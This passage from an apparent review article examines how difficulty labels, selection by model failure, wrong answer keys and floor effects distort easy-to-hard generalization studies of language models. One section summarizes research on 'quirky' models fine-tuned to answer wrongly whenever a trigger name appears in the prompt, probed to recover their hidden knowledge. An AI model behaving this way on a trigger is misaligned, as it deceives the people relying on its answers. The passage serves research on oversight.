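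Even a fresh baseline can be too low if the untrained model is tested under worse conditions. Labiad and colleagues reran an earlier method of solving problems with hints. Its published baseline had used settings that kept the model's attempts similar. When they let the attempts vary more, both with and without hints, the hints lowered the score in 24 of 25 pairings of hint-writer and solver.

### Double dipping

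Neuroscientists argued about this kind of error well before anyone trained language models on easy problems. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* against "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to analyze and then to analyze it. A brain scan measures activity at tens of thousands of small locations called voxels, and researchers usually pick out the ones that seem to respond to whatever they are studying. Some of those voxels only appear to respond because of noise in that scan.

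They demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was alive or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to choose the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, fitting a simple classifier on half of the scanning runs and testing it on the rest. The classifier identified the judgment with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But when they replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated every step, accuracy was again above 90%, because the test runs had helped to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels using separate data, accuracy for the judgment fell to chance. Accuracy for the type of object in the picture fell to about 75%, which was a real effect.

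Kriegeskorte and colleagues then reviewed all 134 papers based on functional brain scans published in five leading journals in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them. The distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may rest on something else, so they did not conclude that those papers were wrong.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives another example that closely matches the case of failed items. Researchers find that a treatment has no effect on a population of neurons as a whole, then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to become more active and the busy ones less. Selecting the items a model failed is like selecting the quiet neurons, and it can make training seem to help on hard items even when it had no effect.

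Zhang and Long showed in coding agents the same selection effect that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had shown with random numbers. They tested a rule that withholds skills from an agent if it already does well without them. On the recorded runs, the rule seemed to beat always providing skills by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs, so that skills could make no difference, and the rule still seemed to gain 4.5 points. On held-out runs it gained 0.1 points. The larger gains appeared because the rule selected runs that had scored well by chance and was then evaluated on those same runs.

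### What survives a biased selection

Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept selecting items as long as the selection could not, by itself, produce the result when there is no real effect. This condition can be checked separately for each comparison in an easy-to-hard experiment.

Choosing the hard set from answers the untrained model gave beforehand doesn't bias the comparison between the easy-trained and the hard-trained copy. If the two kinds of training were equally good, both copies would benefit equally from the rebound caused by luck in those answers, and it would cancel when the experimenter subtracted one score from the other. This is why the last column of the table is the same whichever baseline the experimenter uses. Kordi and colleagues trained a separate copy on each of their ten difficulty bins and tested it on all the others, so every test bin offers comparisons of this kind.

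However, the difference doesn't show what fraction of the gain from hard training easy training can recover, which the SGR was meant to measure. Hard training can lead by 8 points whether easy training achieved almost nothing or nearly as much as hard training. Telling these cases apart still requires an unbiased score for the untrained model.

The comparison also fails if the hard set depends on what one of the trained copies got wrong. Fresh attempts at those items would remove the effect of luck, but the set would still concentrate on that copy's real weaknesses and make the other copy look better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own design. The team kept five families of engineering problems that had proved hard for models during development, then generated new problems from them. The paper cautions that generating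 new problems doesn't undo the selection of families, so its results hold only for those five.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that scores 3% on a set of items can lose at most 3 points, and one that scores 97% can gain at most 3. Difficulty labels from similar models push the starting scores toward 0% in the hardest bins and 100% in the easiest. The shape of a graph of gains across the bins therefore partly reflects each bin's starting score.

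The Rasch model from the previous section can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose training raises a model's ability by one unit, equally for every item. Its accuracy rises by 23 points on items it previously solved 50% of the time, by about 8 points on items it solved 5% of the time, and by about 3 points on items it solved 95% of the time. A reader who saw only these gains might conclude that the training carried over poorly to hard problems, even though we assumed it helped equally everywhere. Comparing copies within one test bin is safer because they all face the same floor and ceiling, which can hide a difference between them but can't reverse their true order.

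For most of the agent-task combinations that Zhang and Long examined, the score could move in only one direction. Without skills, 823 of the 1,421 combinations never succeeded and so could not get worse, while 259 always succeeded and so could not get better. The raw counts of 547 apparent improvements and 169 apparent losses partly reflect this imbalance, so they don't by themselves show how often skills help or hurt.

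Xu and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a model trained on its own majority answers would lose more of its existing abilities where those answers are less reliable. On the AIME problems, the majority answer was right only 26% to 30% of the time, yet the model lost nothing. This was a floor effect, since the model had reliably solved just 8 of the 60 problems before training and had very little to lose. To study losses, they had to build the set of problems that the model solves about half the time.

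*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which looks for changes between versions of commercial models, deals with this before collecting its main data. Its team tried eleven benchmarks on three models, with ten attempts per item, and considered only benchmarks where at least 35% of the items had an accuracy between 10% and 90% for at least one model. They used these trial answers only to choose benchmarks and excluded them from the main analysis. Researchers running an easy-to-hard study have less freedom to filter this way, because dropping every item with near-zero accuracy may discard the problems they call hard.

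## What a set of failed items contains besides hard problems

A model can fail an easy item by chance, and retesting corrects for that. Retesting does not remove two other kinds of unwanted item from the hard set. The first kind exposes a weakness that the labelling models share with the tested model, even if most people would find the item easy. The second kind has a wrong answer in the key, or a question with several defensible answers, so a good response counts as a failure.

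### How one model's failures predict another's

Suppose models A and B each fail a share q of the items, and their failures have a correlation of r. If r is 0, B fails the items that A failed no more often than any others. If r is 1, the two models fail exactly the same items. By the definition of correlation, the share of items that both models fail is

q² + r × q(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the overlap beyond that. If the hard set consists of A's failures, dividing by q gives the share of the hard set that B fails:

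q + r(1 − q)

With a failure rate of 30%, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7r, so B fails 30% of the hard set if r is 0, 65% if r is 0.5, and all of it if r is 1.

Suppose models A and B each fail a share q of the items, their errors have correlation r, and the hard set consists of the items A failed. B then fails a share q(1 − r) of the items A solved, which is 15% when q is 0.3 and r is 0.5. With these values, B's accuracy is 50 percentage points lower on the hard set than on the other items. This drop equals r for any q, so it measures how strongly the two models' errors are correlated but doesn't show why they coincide.

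B's failures can make up less of the hard set when the labelling model, A, is much weaker than B. If A fails half of the items and B fails 10%, B's failures make up at most 20% of the hard set, and only if A fails all of them too.

An item raises r if most solvers get it wrong because it takes ten difficult steps, but also if only models trained on similar text get it wrong. Comparing r between related models with r between unrelated ones can partly separate these causes. If r were 0.4 between unrelated models and 0.6 between models of one family, B would fail 58% of a hard set labeled by an unrelated model and 72% of one labeled by a model from its own family. The extra 14 points would reflect weaknesses of the family, but the 58% could still include weaknesses common to all language models, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

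Shared weaknesses change what the comparison measures, though they don't favor the easy-trained copy over the hard-trained one, since both are tested on the same items. Models might fail a group of items because they misread an unusual answer format. A few easy examples in that format could fix this, and the SGR would be high even though the model had not improved at difficult reasoning. If the models instead fail because they can't make out small details in a picture, training on either easy or hard examples may not help, and the SGR becomes a ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

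### Eighteen models used as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the main controlled test of this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the same test sets with each of 18 language models, then tested all 18 on the items that remained after each filtering. The models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and come from families that predate today's chatbots, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

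In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

The filtering method, AFLite, identifies easy examples from a model's internal representation of each example rather than directly from the model's answers. The model is first trained on the task with a small part of the training data. AFLite then trains 64 simple classifiers on the representations, each on a different random portion of the training data and never on test examples. If at least 75% of the classifiers get a test example right, AFLite removes it as easy. It also removes the most predictable training examples, and repeats the process until few of them are left to remove.

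Phang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of each model on the full training set and scored it on the filtered tests. On the unfiltered MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Stronger filters generally lowered scores on all four datasets, although most models stayed far above chance on the two common-sense tests. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger, possibly because strong filters remove some examples that mislead weak models.

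The ranking of the models also changed from filter to filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that the strongest filters left almost all the scores on these datasets between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can move a model several places. The changes in ranking are therefore weak evidence by themselves that each filter is biased in its own way.

The better evidence comes from filtering items with one copy of a pretrained model and testing another copy. Nearly every model tested this way fell in the ranking, often by several places, although the weakest had no room to fall. None rose, whereas random noise would have moved some up. The two copies were trained separately on the task, so the weaknesses they shared probably came from pretraining. The M-GATE team found little of this bias, which suggests that a mixed panel of labelling models reduces it.

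Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ANLI, a dataset in which people write questions to fool a given model. The second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Only two of the 18 models had been targets in the datasets examined, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

These experiments use small models, so they don't directly show how today's much larger ones would move in a ranking. They also don't train any model on easy items alone. But they vary the labelling model while holding the test data fixed, so they can show that the choice of labelling model matters. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

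### An easy-to-hard study that tested its labelling models

In one easy-to-hard study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), several of the tested models had also helped produce the difficulty labels. The researchers asked whether a model's internal activations reveal the correct answer even when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes if it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt.

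The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between a floor, set by a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions.

Each of the 12 datasets had its own measure of difficulty. The easiest quarter of examples counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For arithmetic problems, for example, the measure was the size of the numbers. For three datasets (science questions, product reviews and pairs of sentences), it was the average loss of the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Six of the eight base models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested were also Pythia models in this size range.

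In an appendix, Mallen and colleagues check whether the hard examples were hard, and find that most of the difficulty labels modestly predicted how well the models did. For the three datasets labeled by Pythia's loss, this check partly compares Pythia with itself. They warn against reading the models' scores as a measure of difficulty for people.

Their main result doesn't seem to depend on the circular labels. The best kind of probe recovered an average of 73% of the gap on the three Pythia-labeled datasets (40%, 92% and 86%) and the same average on the five arithmetic datasets (49% to 88%). The comparison is rough, since the datasets differ in many other ways, but a large distortion would probably have shown up. It makes sense that none did, because the team measured the floor and the ceiling again on the fine-tuned models.

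A more serious problem is that the difficulty labels went out of date. The hard reviews and hard sentence pairs had been hard for Pythia before fine-tuning, but the ceiling probes scored 0.99 and 0.97 out of 1 on them, so the fine-tuned models evidently represented the correct answers to nearly all of them. Good results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence about problems near the limit of what a model can do.

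### Why wrong answer keys collect in the hard set

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, the answer key is wrong for 30 of them, and a model solves 90% of the other 970. The model fails 97 correctly keyed items. It also fails the 30 miskeyed ones, unless it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. If that never happens, 30 of the 127 items in the hard set are miskeyed, or 24%, compared with 3% of the full dataset.

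In general, if a share m of the items is miskeyed and the model solves a share a of the sound ones, the miskeyed share of its failures is

m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − a))

The table keeps m at 3% and varies the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items failed | Miskeyed items failed | Miskeyed share of the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 70% | 291 | 30 | 9% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
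| 95% | 48.5 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 30 | 76% |

As the labelling model improves, miskeyed items make up a larger share of its hard set. Requiring repeated failures reduces the effect of luck but increases this share further, because additional attempts remove some of the sound items and hardly any of the miskeyed ones.

Wrong keys in the test items have a limited effect on the SGR. If every copy of the model scores zero on the miskeyed items, all three scores shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio is unchanged. The raw gains still shrink. A true gain of 15 points would appear as about 11 points in a hard set with 24% wrong keys, and chance differences would matter more.

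Wrong keys do more harm in the hard training data. If the experimenter also picks the hard training items by model failure, the hard-trained copy learns from a set in which perhaps a quarter of the answers are wrong, while the easy-trained copy gets nearly clean data. Suppose training on clean hard data would gain 15 points and training on easy data gains 12, for an SGR of 80%. If the wrong answers cut the gain from hard training to 12 points, the SGR rises to 100%, and easy training looks as good as hard training only because of the errors in the hard data.

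Ambiguous questions collect in the hard set in much the same way. Phang and colleagues measured this on MNLI and SNLI, where five people labeled each test example and an example entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. On the full test sets, annotators agreed with the accepted label 88.5% of the time for MNLI and 88.1% for SNLI. On the examples left by the strongest filter, agreement fell to 73.2% for both. Agreement was about 90% on the examples that the filters removed first, whichever model did the filtering.

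People may disagree about an example because it is ambiguous, mislabeled, or hard enough that careful readers make mistakes, so low agreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They note that low-agreement examples can be useful if a model has to predict how people's answers are distributed, but that marking the model's answers simply right or wrong is inadequate.

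### Audits of failed and disputed questions

Recent audits have found wrong answer keys concentrated among disputed questions, as the arithmetic predicts. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found that the key was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions. Those 63 are 1.2% of all the questions but 91% of the disputed ones.

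*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more detailed audit of medical questions, again with 12 models. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 questions without seeing the 12 models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked every objection. Objections held up for 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. They held up for 59 (63%) of the 94 questions that all 12 models missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer.

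The audit also included 60 questions that every model had solved. At most six objections were confirmed outside the two groups just described, so the keys for the solved questions were mostly fine. Removing all 125 questions with confirmed objections raised each model's accuracy by only two or three points and barely changed their ranking. Bad keys can therefore make up most of a set of shared failures even when they have little effect on a benchmark's overall scores.

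Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 mostly expert-level questions, chosen partly because models failed to answer them. Under the reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), most questions should be at graduate level or above, but easier ones are allowed if the model can't answer them correctly. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review all 2,500 questions, checked the answers against repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain because the team lacked the expertise or sources to settle them.

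This doesn't mean that three quarters of HLE's answers are wrong, because for some of the 1,143 the team corrected only the published explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. Zhai and colleagues report that on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% after the corrections and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 47%. On the full text-only set, the gains were mostly between 8 and 10 points. These figures imply that the team changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

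One of the corrected questions concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the draft the larger model should accept if the two models are identical. HLE's answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly about the method would have been marked wrong.

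After the corrections, all seven models with reported scores did better on the changed questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole, though they had done far worse on them before. Much of the apparent difficulty of these questions therefore came from errors in the questions and answers. The results may exaggerate the effect of those errors, because the benchmark as a whole still includes uncertain questions and because the team used models' answers as part of its evidence, which could have pulled some corrections toward what models tend to say. Several members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which is among the seven, but its gain was similar to the others'.

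Other HLE questions have more than one reasonable answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started with 90 of the physics questions and dropped 11 while marking models' solutions. One, about metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

It is hard to say how many of HLE's bad questions come from selecting by model failure, because difficult questions are prone to errors anyway. Experts wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, which measures difficulty by human effort. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update described the following month in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath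 Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of them. HLE would probably have contained many bad questions even without model screening, and screening by failure can only raise their share.

A model can also fail because of how the experimenter asks or marks a question. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally required some answers to match the key exactly, so models lost credit for writing "the entire limb" where the key had the same words joined by an underscore. After the team made one exact-match question multiple-choice, the share of models that got it right rose from 0% to 96%, although the options may also have made the question easier.

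*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly in a set of statistics exams. Two had wrong answer keys. The rest were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another part of the exam that the models had not seen. Nobody could reliably answer questions of the last kind, and more training would not help.

### Telling a wrong key from a shared mistake

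Dropping every item on which the models agree with each other but disagree with the answer key would have worked well for cleaning the hard set in the MMLU audit. But models that share a weakness also agree on wrong answers, so this rule would remove some of the failures that a safety researcher most wants to find.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all usable model answers matched each other but not the answer key. The paper treats these questions only as candidates for a wrong key, because the models' errors were far from independent. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the questions were shuffled to break the link between the models. Wrong keys may explain some of that agreement, since two models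 that both choose the right answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

Agreement is an even poorer guide on difficult material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of the tests, between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, which is aimed at experts, 79% were. The key is unlikely to be mistaken on so many of those questions, so the candidate answers must often have shared the same error.

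Someone therefore has to check the disputed items by hand, or at least with a method that doesn't depend on the models' votes. Checking only the failures introduces a bias, because it finds the wrong keys that lowered models' scores and misses those that models happened to match, so corrections can only raise the scores. The medical audit guarded against this bias by including questions that every model had solved.

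### The case for weak models as stand-ins for people

One reply is that an experimenter may want the labelling model's weaknesses, since real supervisors also have limits. Hase and colleagues used weak models to stand in for such supervisors. Mallen and colleagues relate their setup to "sandwiching", in which the model being studied is more capable than the annotators who help train it but less capable than the experts who check the result. A small model can take the place of the annotators. Some overlap between its failures and the tested model's is then realistic, because people also struggle most with some of the problems that are hard for strong models.

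This argument works better when the labelling model is much weaker than the tested one. As the example of A and B showed, labels from a weaker model limit how much of the hard set the tested model can already be failing. The hard set also has a smaller share of wrong keys, 6% when the labelling model's accuracy is 50%, according to the table above. But a strong tested model may solve nearly all the sound items in that set, and then most of its remaining failures will again be on bad items.

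The argument holds only if the weak model fails the items that people can't label. A person may be unable to label a physics problem for lack of knowledge or time, while a small model may fail an item because it can't count the letters in a word, a task any supervisor could check. How often human and model-derived difficulty labels agree is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

### How much of the difficulty is common to all models

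Model-derived labels reflect more than the quirks of one model. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with a single model lowered the scores of almost all the others, including models with different designs and training data. Kordi and colleagues found that their labels carried over to a family of models outside the labelling pool. Neither result would have occurred if failures were mostly specific to individual models.

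But wrong answer keys produce the same pattern. Suppose models A and B each solve 90% of the sound items in the earlier dataset, where 30 of the 1,000 items are miskeyed, and their errors on the sound items are independent. Both fail the 30 miskeyed items and, by chance, about 10 of the sound ones. Each model fails 12.7% of the dataset, but B fails 31% of the items that A failed. The wrong keys alone produce a correlation of 0.21 between the models' errors.

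Adding more labelling models doesn't remove this effect. A large pool averages out the quirks of individual models, but competent models all tend to fail a miskeyed item, so its success rate stays low. In the worst case, all the miskeyed items land in the hardest bin. With ten equal bins, as in the design used by Kordi and colleagues, a dataset with 3% miskeyed items would then have wrong keys for 30% of the items in that bin. A pool with many weak models would spread the miskeyed items across more bins, because weak models also fail many sound items.

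Some difficulty is therefore shared across models, but the correlations between them give only an upper limit on how much real difficulty they have in common. Checking the answer keys removes one source of inflation. Weaknesses shared by all language models would still inflate the correlations, and testing more language models cannot reveal them.

### Items that models failed and people find easy

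Questions that models fail can be easy for people. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (HFE; Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in groups of four, each group built around one original question. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged it easy for people without special knowledge. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

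When the team tested 18 models, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A set built from model failures can therefore be nearly solved by the time anyone uses it. The lenient entry rule helps explain this result. If five models each had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts would be 64%, so many questions could qualify through occasional errors. The five screening models also date from May and June 2026 or earlier, and newer models had come out by November.

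HFE is therefore poor evidence against stricter labels, such as those that require a model to fail all 128 attempts. But it does count against using model failure as a proxy for human difficulty, because the failed items include tasks almost anyone can do, such as counting coffee mugs.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly. The five best models did so for 86% of the groups on average, and the weakest model in the paper's charts did so for only 19%. If difficulty were measured by a weaker tested model's errors, many of these questions would still count as hard, and much of that difficulty would come from trouble with visual perception.

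## School grades and expert ratings as the measure of difficulty

School grades and expert ratings avoid the circularity of model-derived labels, but a question that is hard for people can be easy for the model. A good score on such a question is weak evidence of easy-to-hard generalization.

### The main experiment

Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, so their results apply to models of that time. Their ARC questions carry three human labels: the school grade, an expert's difficulty rating from 1 to 3, and a level in Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks questions by the thinking they require, from remembering a fact to evaluating. From MMLU they took high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. They sorted the questions in GSM8K and StrategyQA by the number of reasoning steps. StrategyQA is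 a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

The prompt contained ten solved examples for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two datasets. The table gives the SGR on the hard set, averaged over five random draws of examples.

| Dataset | Label | Easy | Hard | SGR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | < 0.0001 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.003 |
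| ARC | Bloom level | 1–2 | 4–5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | < 0.0001 |
| MMLU | Education level | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 0.016 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.079 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.013 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, estimated by resampling both the test questions and the training draws 100,000 times. All six estimates fall between 70% and 100%, but most of the intervals are wide. The interval for StrategyQA runs from −21% to 165%, so the data are consistent both with easy examples doing slight harm and with easy examples beating hard ones. Only the intervals for ARC's school grades and Bloom levels lie entirely above 70%. The p-values test whether the SGR differs from zero, that is, whether easy examples are better than none, so they don't resolve this uncertainty.

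The intervals are wide partly because the SGR divides by the gap between the hard-trained and untrained scores. On the college questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% untrained, 53.5% with high-school examples and 53.6% with college examples. The 5.3-point gap amounts to about 32 of the 603 questions, so six more misses by the model with high-school examples would have lowered the SGR by 19 points. For ARC's school grades, Hase and colleagues report corresponding scores of 83.1%, 89.7% and 89.9%. That gap is only slightly larger in percentage points, but it amounts to about 108 of the 1,588 hard questions, so six more misses would have lowered the SGR by about 6 points. GSM8K has a much larger gap, so its wide interval probably reflects its small hard set (333 problems) and differences between the five sets of examples.

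Testing on questions of every difficulty narrows the intervals to 1.00 ± 0.27 for MMLU and 0.87 ± 0.32 for StrategyQA. But many of those questions are easy, so these figures are weaker evidence about hard ones.

The team also trained Llama-2-70b on 160 items, either by fitting a small classifier to its activations or by fine-tuning it. Results were broadly similar, except that fine-tuning on GSM8K gave an SGR of only about 50%. On MMLU, the SGR also stayed near 100% for Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b.

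### From third grade to college

In a further test, Hase and colleagues kept the college questions as the hard set and took the training examples from ARC. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. This 17-point gap reflects a small difference in scores, 52.2% versus 51.3%, or about five questions. The difference is probably real, since three other large models also scored 0.3 to 1.1 points lower with third-grade examples. The drop from high-school to eighth-grade examples is harder to interpret, because the dataset changes as well as the difficulty.

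Hase (2024), writing for general readers in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, said that a model scores almost as well on college questions after training on third-grade questions as after training on college ones. This holds for Llama-2-70b's raw accuracy, which was 51.3% after third-grade training and 53.6% after college training. But the untrained model was only 5.3 points behind the college-trained one, and training on third-grade questions closed a little over half of that gap.

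### The same questions sorted by model loss

Hase and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment with the questions sorted by the loss of four smaller models, the description-length measure described earlier. This is the closest published comparison of human and model-derived labels within one study. ARC has three versions of the loss label, which differ in how the team trained the small models. MMLU and StrategyQA have only the version with no training, and GSM8K, the fourth dataset, has none. The SGRs below are calculated from the rounded scores on each hard set.

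| Dataset | Label | Untrained | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 83.1% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 97% |
| ARC | Loss, no training | 71.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 81% |
| ARC | Loss, small classifier | 68.9% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79% |
| ARC | Loss, fine-tuning | 65.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84% |
| MMLU | Education level | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 98% |
| MMLU | Loss, no training | 37.4% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 116% |
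| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 60.9% | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% |
| StrategyQA | Loss, no training | 26.9% | 66.6% | 83.6% | 70% |

Sorting by loss lowered the untrained score in every case, by 11 to 17 points on ARC and by 34 on StrategyQA. This drop is largely built into a model-derived label. The SGR changed much less, falling on ARC, rising on MMLU and hardly moving on StrategyQA. Easy examples still recovered at least 70% of the gain in every row. The paper gives no intervals for the loss-based figures, so the SGR changes on MMLU and StrategyQA may be noise. The fall in SGR on ARC is more believable, because all three versions agree and the lead of hard over easy examples grew from 0.2 points to between 2.1 and 2.7.

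Some of that fall may come from a stricter cutoff. Under the loss label, the 30% of questions with the highest loss count as hard, whereas under the grade label, the hard questions are the eighth-grade ones, which make up 45% of the ARC test items. A fairer comparison would use the same share of questions under both labels.

On StrategyQA, Llama-2-70b got 27% of the hard questions right without examples, well below the 50% expected from chance, so it must share some mistaken preference with the smaller models. With hard examples it reached 84%, well above the 73% it got on the whole dataset with randomly chosen examples. A bias toward one answer would explain both figures. If models without examples tend to answer "no", the questions they get wrong mostly have the answer "yes", and examples drawn from those questions teach the model to answer "yes". An SGR of 70% would then measure how well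 the examples correct a bias and have little to do with difficult reasoning.

The choice among labels that use no model can matter just as much. When the team sorted StrategyQA by the number of words in the question, the three scores were 60.7%, 64.2% and 68.8%, for an SGR of 43%. The paper describes the SGR as high across all these measures, which overstates the result for question length.

### Hard for people, but not for the model

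Eighth-grade questions are not very hard for an untrained model that answers 83% of them correctly. Untrained, Llama-2-70b scored 52.2% on the high-school questions and 48.3% on the college questions, so the college questions were hard for it, but only slightly harder than the high-school ones. A person needs several years of study to get from one level to the other, but the model's scores differed by only about four points, so carrying over what it learned from one set to the other may not have required much.

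School grade also partly reflects when a topic is taught. A student who hasn't reached eighth grade may not know an easily remembered fact from that year's curriculum, while a language model has been trained on textbooks for every grade. Human difficulty ratings for contest mathematics have also become a weaker measure of difficulty for models. Epoch AI reports that by the time of OpenAI's GPT-5, several models scored above 95% on contest problems rated 2 to 5 on a scale designed for human contestants.

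Memorized answers can also produce a high SGR. Hase and colleagues ran the StrategyQA experiment on Qwen-72B, which appears to have been trained on the dataset, including worked reasoning. On the hard questions it scored 55.7% untrained, 85.1% with easy examples and 84.9% with hard ones. The resulting SGR of about 101% is the highest of the three models they compared on these questions, but it is the least informative because either kind of example was apparently enough to elicit the memorized answers.

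The GSM8K baseline has a related problem. Llama-2-70b solved 5% of the problems without examples and 56% with eight worked examples. Eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have had most of this ability already, and the zero-shot prompt didn't elicit it. That makes the baseline too low, which inflates the SGR. On the hard GSM8K problems, the model scored 23.7% with easy examples and 28.2% with hard ones. If a better zero-shot prompt had reached 20% on them, the SGR would have been 45% instead of 79%.

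Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples only show the model what an answer should look like, using prompts made of trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. They rejected that explanation because performance depended on the difficulty of the examples and not just on their format. Even so, they aimed only to draw out knowledge that the model might already have, not to teach it anything new.

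That is a reasonable aim. They add that they could not have answered the MMLU questions themselves, and a supervisor in that position gains a lot if easy examples get a model to answer correctly. But the result then applies to problems the model can already solve. It doesn't show that a model trained on easy problems would learn to solve harder ones it could not solve before, which is a different and more ambitious kind of easy-to-hard generalization.

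### Checking human labels against model accuracy

Hase and colleagues tested the labels by giving Llama-2-70b randomly chosen examples. Its accuracy was lower on items labeled harder, which they took as evidence that each label captures something meaningful about difficulty.

This check brings model failure back into the measure of difficulty. If researchers accept a human label only when the tested model does worse on the items it marks as hard, then the decline in accuracy is a condition of using the label, not a finding about the model. Suppose a team tries twenty human ratings and keeps the five on which accuracy falls. Every graph in its paper will slope downward, even though people assigned all the ratings. Hase and colleagues did not drop any human label for failing the check, so their graphs are still evidence about the model.

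The check also measures the wrong thing for supervision. A set of questions that Llama-2-70b can answer but most people can't would fail the check, even though a model could help its supervisors with just such questions.

Human error rates would be a better test. Hase and colleagues cite figures showing that experts answer an estimated 90% of MMLU questions correctly, but at most 72% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are averages for whole tests, so they can't confirm that one question is harder than another, but they show that people label harder material less accurately.

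The team used these figures to justify a further experiment in which hard training data had twice as many wrong answers as easy data. With a small classifier on top of Llama-2-70b, training on easy data gave better results on MMLU college questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Easy data also did better more often than not when the answers were clean but each hard item cost twice as much to collect.

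### Where the MATH levels come from

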